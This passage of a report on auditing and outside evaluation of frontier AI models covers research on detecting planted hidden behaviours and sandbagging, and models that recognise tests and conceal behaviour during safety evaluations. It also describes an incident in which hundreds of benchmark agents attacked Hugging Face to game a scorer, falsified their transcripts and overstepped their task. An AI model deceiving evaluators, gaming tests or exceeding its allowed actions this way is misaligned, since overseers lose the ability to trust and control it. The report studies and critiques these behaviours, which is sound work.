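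Later experiments support much of Casper and colleagues' argument about hidden behaviour. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), Talaei, Chinta and colleagues gave language models a hidden preference for owls or the soft drink Fanta. An automated auditor that could only chat with the models found the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. The researchers then used the weights of the suspect model and the original it came from. They attached a small add-on to the original and trained it to imitate the suspect. Because the add-on was too small to copy every difference, it mainly picked up the strongest one and exaggerated it. The auditor's success rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta.

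The same access was much less useful when the researchers used a larger add-on or retrained the whole model. The auditor then found the Fanta preference in only 47% of sessions and did worse on owls than with chat alone. The successful add-on worked similarly to the method that had planted the preference, which may have made the fault easier to find than one with another origin.

Evidence also supports letting auditors train a model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) created five pairs of models, with one model in each pair misbehaving only when there were signs that nobody was reviewing its answers. Ten prompting methods failed to tell the paired models apart. The researchers then trained each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but allowed only 5% of its parameters to change. In every pair,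 the model that already had the behaviour learned it more strongly than the other. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. A developer could offer this training through a remote service, without handing over the weights.

The sandbagging experiment gives more qualified support. Training on a single correct example removed the fault, restoring full performance in every model that had been concealing its abilities. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't concealing anything, so the auditors couldn't treat an improvement as proof of concealment.

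Access to training data may matter as much as access to the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors using a fixed set of black-box tests found nothing until they knew who the politician was. Even then, no test succeeded more than 17% of the time. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out the harmful examples, though less precisely when those examples made up a smaller share of the data.

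Other results suggest that auditors do not always need full access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues' auditors gained little from seeing inside the model when they looked for a fairness gap, so a regulator that wants better bias audits of hiring tools should probably ask for more records first. In tests for lies, most of the benefit of seeing inside came from a single hidden layer. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat every tool that used the model's internals.

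The AuditBench result is not a reason to turn down deeper access. Someone with the weights can still run every black-box test, so in principle the extra access can only help, but an auditor has limited time and may spend it on a tool that produces misleading clues. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a small model from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their auditor, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools. Goyal and colleagues varied only how much of the model's calculations an auditor could read. They did not test training the model further or reading the developer's records, two of the main benefits that Casper and colleagues had claimed.

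### Planted faults and real ones

None of these success rates applies directly to a commercial audit. Goyal and colleagues' fairness and swapped-answer tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. Talaei and colleagues mostly used a language model with 3 billion parameters. The saboteurs, versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, were much closer to the models companies sell.

Planting a fault can also make it easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training tends to leave a small, recognisable trace inside a model, while a fault that arises by accident may be more spread out. But experimenters often train their models to resist detection, which an ordinary developer has no reason to do, so the sandbagging result is probably too pessimistic a guide to audits of products such as a biased hiring tool.

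The auditors usually knew that the experimenters had probably planted a fault, and often knew what kind. This gave them a large advantage over auditors of a new product, who may have no such hints. Lamerton and Roger's fixed tests, for example, went from no detections to a few once the auditors knew the politician's name.

A few researchers have begun to test their methods on faults that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Their own test prompts didn't reveal this fault, but a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that triggered it. When at most 10% of its trainable parameters could change, the model learned to make such claims far more readily than it learned to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found. However,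 Kane and colleagues already knew about the fault, and they have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

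## Outside evaluations of frontier models and what companies did about them

Outsiders who evaluate a new frontier model don't know which faults it has, and they usually have only a few weeks to look for them. These evaluators include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Most of their work is evaluation rather than auditing, in Brundage and colleagues' sense.

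Developers still run most of the tests that the public hears about. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally and funded some of the outsiders who ran the rest. Outside evaluation also depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which often give evaluators very little time, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

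### What evaluators test

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four areas of testing. The institute tests whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology or carry out a cyberattack, whether it might manipulate people's beliefs or give them unsafe advice, how well it can act on its own over many steps, and how well its safeguards withstand attack. The American programme is narrower. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that leading US companies agreed in 2026 to submit models before release for tests of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

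UK AISI planned its tests in three tiers, with a worrying result in one tier leading to the next.

| Tier | Work involved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days to run; one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Prompts and attacks tailored to the model, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes experiments with human volunteers | Several weeks |

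The automated tasks include "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. In the experiments with volunteers, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with existing tools such as internet search. The difference in their results shows how much the model adds to what people could already do.

The tiers save time, but if the automated questions miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the slower tests that might have found it. UK AISI said it did not yet know how well results from one tier predict results from the next.

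The institute also asks for more access than an ordinary customer gets. It wants a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide whether the model could answer. It wants to switch off other safeguards, fine-tune the model and talk to the developer's own testers. Because the time before a release is short, it writes its experiments and drafts its report before it receives the model.

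*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that even with this access, pre-release tests reveal little about how a company uses its models internally.

### How a finding reaches the developer

Government testers report their findings directly to the company's technical staff. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings with UK AISI between May and August 2025. UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. The repeated attacks tested whether the fixes worked, a check that most of the audits of hiring tools and online platforms lacked.

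An independent evaluator that tests a model before release reports to the developer first, and the public may learn the result only from the system card. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI's terms required evaluators to get the company's approval before publishing work done under a pre-release confidentiality agreement.

Researchers with no such relationship may have nowhere to send a finding. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many of these researchers don't report the flaws they discover, or tell only one developer when several companies' models are affected. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company.

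### Repairs that companies have documented

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to test the security of the company's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

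CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were harmless, because other protections seemed to block any attack. It found a way around those protections only after further analysis. A team with less time, or without experts in both conventional security and AI, might well have reported that the flaws posed no danger.

A second case led to a larger change. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found a general method of evading the software that blocks harmful requests to its models. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that method.

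Both accounts come from the companies. NIST (CAISI's parent body) and UK AISI confirm that the evaluations led to concrete security improvements, but refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. Neither agency has published enough for an outsider to check each repair. Even so, these cases are better documented than HireVue's repair, for which ORCAA had only the company's statement.

The companies also credit some of the results to deeper access. Anthropic gave testers its safeguard designs and the scores its filters assigned to each request. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access helps testers find faults quickly, but real attackers don't have it and would find some of those faults much harder to discover.

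It can be hard to tell whether a company fixed a fault because an outside evaluator reported it. In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so often in Apollo's tests, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic later released the model. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes the company's reply that it had seen much the same behaviour itself. Anthropic attributed the results largely to the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions, which it had not yet addressed when Apollo ran its tests. It said it had since largely mitigated the problem, which it might have done without Apollo's report.

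### How often companies respond

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often companies respond to evaluators' findings, which individual successes can't show. They collected frontier-model reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on them.

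| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 of 211 (19%) |
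| Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it rested on empirical evidence and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. This makes it harder for companies to dismiss the list as academic worries, because developers have said they take these kinds of hazards seriously.

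The researchers counted a company's response only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The mitigation also had to be in proportion to the risk. A general statement that the company had strengthened its safeguards would not be enough. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent repair is the sort of record that could qualify.

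The 86% is therefore the share of findings without a qualifying public record, and companies may have acted on some of them. A company may keep quiet about a security fix to avoid helping attackers, or correct a fault in its next model without mentioning who found it. If it had already noticed the problem, as Anthropic said it had with Claude Opus 4, it might see no reason to credit an outsider.

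Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had a qualifying response, but some repairs may have gone unrecorded. If companies publicly documented and attributed half of their adequate responses, they responded adequately to about 28% of the findings. If they did so for only a quarter, the figure would be about 56%. Nobody knows the true share, so we can't tell from the study how many faults remain.

It also leaves out any fault that an evaluator reported privately and never published. Some of the dozen or more vulnerability reports that UK AISI sent to OpenAI may describe such faults. If companies fix private findings more readily than public ones, the published record understates how responsive they are. But companies benefit from publicising successful repairs, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, so unpublicised repairs probably don't account for all 154 missing records. Customers and regulators who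 want assurance also can't rely on repairs they have no way to verify.

Policymakers also paid attention more often than they acted. They took up about one adverse finding in five, but the result was binding in only one case. The Belfer Center researchers compare this with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, company responses and checking that fixes have worked.

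### Audit cards and missing context

Readers can't judge a clean result unless they know what access and time the evaluators had. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary, which they call an audit card, that would put this context in one place. It covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are and what expertise they have;
- what they evaluated and for what purpose;
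- how they did it;
- what access, time, computing power and money they had;
- how they were chosen and paid;
- who reviewed the work and how readers can ask for corrections.

For each subject, the auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model answered 40% of biology questions correctly. The card might add that the evaluator had four days, used the public version of the model, and assumed that a malicious user would get no better answers than the evaluator. A reader could then see that 40% might be well below what the model can do.

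Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what they evaluated and 1.15 on how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 on access and resources. Thirteen of the 20 disclosed nothing about access. The reports averaged 0.15 on how the auditors were chosen and paid, and all seven reports from UK AISI, METR and Apollo scored zero on this.

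These grades measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report could earn full marks for admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The newest report is nearly two years old, and evaluators may have improved their reporting since. But a company could use an audit card now, without waiting for a law or a better test. The card would make audit-washing harder because readers would see on the first page if the search had been narrow.

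### Tests that lag behind the models

Evaluators often have to test new abilities with methods designed for older ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking them questions as a user would. Models now also work as agents that use software and take many steps toward a goal. A model's correct answers about how a cyberattack works don't establish whether it could carry one out against a real network.

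Even a suitable test gives different results depending on how much effort evaluators put into it. A model may fail a task when simply asked to do it, then succeed with better instructions, a web browser and several attempts. UK AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out nearly as much ability from a model as a well-motivated attacker could. A new tool or training technique can also raise a model's abilities after the evaluators have finished.

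UK AISI has found models cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which can inflate their scores. Its staff read the transcripts by hand to remove such cases, and to the best of the institute's knowledge, no successful cheating remains in its published results. This is a sensible check, but it can't rule out cheating that the reviewers failed to recognise.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko spoke to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a part of training if the company has a specialist in it and they don't. Few outside groups could meet that standard for a large developer.

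### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes research by OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic in which frontier models distinguished evaluations from real use very reliably. Some models reasoned about how to respond strategically. A model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities or act more cooperatively than it would in normal use, which would make it seem safer than it is.

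Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. An evaluator will then see misbehaviour in about 1% of tests, and has a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 independent tests. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be about 0.003%. Running more tests would help here, but it wouldn't help against a model that recognised every test.

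In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, tested whether models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. They gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan had changed the names on CVs. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason longer and more critically. The experiment shows that an evaluator's apparent identity can change the result, but the average effects were small, so it doesn't show that past evaluations were badly wrong.

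This behaviour is also becoming harder to detect. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such signs are no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable by humans, but this would help only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model has recognised.

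Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, for example in ordinary use. Krywko reports that Steinhardt is less convinced, because random samples don't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Records of real use avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they come too late to inform the decision to release a model, and a rare fault may not appear in the sample.

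Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that Apollo, METR and UK AISI all found evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reasoned about its safety evaluations and concealed its behaviour during them. The US government cleared the model under a voluntary framework on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July. Because of the evidence of concealment, the model's good results in those tests deserve less weight than the same results from a model that couldn't tell it was being tested, though the evidence doesn't show that GPT-5.6 was too dangerous to release.

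### What evaluators say they cannot establish

UK AISI considers the science too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, since they don't reflect how people use models in practice.

Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect tests of the model. Testing directly whether a model can help cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, so evaluators use safer tasks as stand-ins and then have to show that the stand-ins are realistic. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as who is using it and what other resources they have, so two evaluators could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

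### Who should have to prove what

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think that evaluations do more harm than good, because they leave the public to prove that AI is dangerous. Their argument has six steps:

1. Leading AI experts have warned of a risk of extinction, but disagree widely about how large it is and how to make AI safe.
2. When experts disagree about a danger this serious, developers should have to prove that their work won't cause a catastrophe before they continue.
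3. Evaluators start from the opposite rule, under which a company may continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous.
4. Evaluators can't prove that a model is safe, so the absence of a bad result is not the proof that developers owe.
5. Even when evaluators do find a danger, no law forces the company to stop.
6. Evaluations therefore leave the burden of proof on the public, while giving an impression of oversight and drawing money and talent away from campaigns for binding laws.

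Much of this is hard to dispute. The experts' warnings and disagreements are public, and UK AISI itself says it can't certify safety. The claim that nothing forces companies to act is now a little too strong, because California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks. But the claim is close to what the Belfer researchers found, which was one binding action among 211 adverse findings.

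The second step is a judgment about values, and people who accept all the facts can still reject it. They may think that the benefits of AI justify some risk, or that no developer could prove that a catastrophe won't happen, so the rule would amount to a ban. Many of the critics would accept a ban, and some openly want one on superintelligence.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that evaluators moved the burden of proof. In most countries, a company may develop software unless a law forbids it, so the public already had to make the case for restrictions before anyone evaluated a frontier model. Defenders of evaluations reply that a stricter regime would need the same evidence, because a law requiring developers to demonstrate safety would be hard to apply without tests, thresholds for unacceptable results and people trained to judge them. American drug regulation developed in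 stages in this way. Manufacturers did not have to prove that a new drug was effective until 1962, by which time a federal agency already had experience reviewing drugs.

Suppose an evaluator spends two weeks on a model and finds nothing alarming but can't rule out a dangerous ability. The company can release the model under a voluntary system, but on the same findings, the rule the critics want would make it wait until somebody produced better evidence.

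This reply is a good defence of developing evaluations, but a weaker one of the terms on which companies now accept them. It also doesn't answer the charge that evaluations crowd out campaigns for regulation, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. The 40 findings that policymakers took up are some evidence that evaluations can help such campaigns, though the researchers who counted them could not say what the same money and staff would have achieved campaigning for a law.

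## Investigations inside OpenAI and Anthropic: access, redaction and publication

In the second half of 2026, outside researchers worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic with far more access than evaluators usually get in pre-release tests. At OpenAI, they investigated why AI agents had attacked another company, and at Anthropic they estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Both companies shared confidential records and kept the right to cut confidential details from the published reports.

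### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of the agents, which were each meant to work in isolation, cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week later because its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

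OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the seven questions they agreed with the company:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
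- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded three questions that METR had earlier suggested for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

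The report therefore explains what the agents did but not why OpenAI took a week to notice. The public has to rely on the company's account for that. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but went back twice because the first records were too limited. OpenAI had picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which made them a poor basis for estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised.

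The extra records changed the findings. The researchers had thought, for example, that a term used throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was a name for an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for ways to trick the scoring software, which led to the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. The agents went ahead even though they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

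### What the OpenAI investigation could not settle

The researchers could not run the internal prototype that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out some useful experiments, such as giving the model a solvable task or a clearer prohibition to see whether it still joined an attack.

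They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. To check whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

Some of the records may have been unreliable. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions. The falsifications the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no sign of successful tampering on a larger scale, but could not rule it out.

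Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. One agent described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The researchers noticed that error but expect they missed others, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

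Redaction seems to have done less harm to this report than the limits on scope and time did. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text.

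METR took no fee, but its researchers write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their findings. The disclosure is helpful, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not depended on companies for access.

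### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent longer at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. METR again took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

The team wanted to know how much AI was accelerating AI research. If better models help a company build still better ones, progress may keep speeding up and leave less time to make each model safe. According to METR's report, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data Anthropic shared included figures on each stage of training and the computing power used, test scores for unreleased models, the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future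 model.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the figures behind this:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
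| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

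METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If we divide the doubling on a multiplicative scale, AI alone would raise the pace by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure, and its forecasts for when AI can replace human researchers moved much earlier as a result. METR called the 80% substantially uncertain, so forecasts based on it are uncertain too.

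Confidential scores for unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They also make it much harder to argue that there was one sudden jump in ability and no lasting change of pace, which Mowshowitz notes someone could argue from the released models alone.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic's risk report

METR also checked Anthropic's public statements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

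Anthropic's safety policy sets that kind of threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. To cross it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause of the speedup (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the OpenAI incident, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

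*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, which gave different impressions of how close AI was to doubling the speed of research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

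Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out uncertainty that mattered a great deal so close to a threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have known this. Deeper access had helped some auditors find planted faults in models, and in this case it helped METR find a problem with Anthropic's account of its own research.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it reviewed the same part of the company's February risk report and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One reason was that the report relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR faulted for its sample size, questions and framing. These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can publish adverse conclusions even when the company has the right to redact.

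Shortly before METR's reports appeared on 5 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have contributed to the change, but the earlier warning suggests that Anthropic was already moving towards that conclusion.

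### Evidence that only METR has seen

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

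These terms prevent a company from keeping the reassuring parts of a report and cutting the rest without telling readers. In Anthropic's case, readers know that the public evidence is incomplete, and they know what METR concluded from the full evidence. They still can't judge whether METR was right. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might read it differently.

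According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, which a forecaster would need to judge whether the acceleration will last. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the report. He also supported journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for METR's full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off Anthropic continues to assess.

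Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something may not be a good reason to keep it from a committee that has to scrutinise the risks. This is a strong reply to Anthropic's stated reason, since a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. If Anthropic objected that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, that would be an argument for strict handling rules more than for refusal.

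### The dispute over embedded evaluators

While METR was at Anthropic, the big developers were negotiating longer-term arrangements with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly promised that evaluators would be free to publish, but on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both had privately sought significant control over publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies.

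| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise in September | Evaluators can publish key findings "without editorial control" | Evaluators should have "editorial independence" |
| Position in talks until at least 5 October, according to Reuters' sources | Strict control over publication | Strict control over publication |
| Reply to Reuters | Evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish; it reviews and signs off reports by new firms | It does not want to approve whole reports; it usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose large cuts |

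The report of strict control comes from two unnamed people, one of whom said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Stan also describes a contract seen by Reuters, which stated that the labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. So the two companies may have offered different evaluators different terms.

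Even so, Anthropic confirms in its reply that it keeps the right to approve a new firm's report while the firm learns how Anthropic's models work. That right is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control. An inexperienced evaluator might misread a test result or reveal something dangerous, but a right to correct errors and remove secrets would deal with both problems.

Requiring a company's sign-off before publication can do more damage than redaction because the company can block the whole report. Readers can see which redactions an evaluator has listed, but they can't tell when a report has been withheld.

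On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR will publish the results. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

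Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR's work at Anthropic does better on expertise than on repeatability, because nobody outside the company can repeat an analysis of redacted data. Hugging Face has an interest in how these arrangements develop, because the OpenAI agents attacked it and it is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic.

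Some experts cited by Reuters were more concerned that, without agreed standards and legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their models. A company can also turn an evaluator away. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to UK AISI for testing.

### The developers' reasons for limits

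Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

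Security is the most convincing of the companies' reasons. A full description of how a model evades a safeguard would help people who want to do the same. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available AI models at its expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a part of the network that it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers took no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

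These incidents justify strict conditions on how evaluators store data, but not control over their conclusions, because knowing that a risk is high helps an attacker very little.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from the findings. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The Anthropic assessment is a clear example, because anyone asking how fast a company's research is moving will want to know how much computing power it uses and how its training methods are improving, as would a rival.

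Anthropic's argument that disclosure could accelerate other developers is also partly about safety, because the whole industry might move faster if rivals copied its methods. But the same redactions protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. Byrne said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

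The developers also fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Employees may be less frank in interviews if they know a colleague is watching, which would weaken one of the main advantages of embedding evaluators.

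The second measure would restrict audits more if it applied to whole organisations rather than individuals. METR had people at OpenAI on 15 and 16 August, when its work at Anthropic had already begun. It could have complied with a ban on individuals by using separate teams, but a ban on organisations would have ruled out one of the two investigations. That would be a serious loss because there are so few qualified evaluators. The companies' own researchers also pose a risk, since they know the same secrets and can leave for a rival.

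### Ways to protect secrets without hiding the findings

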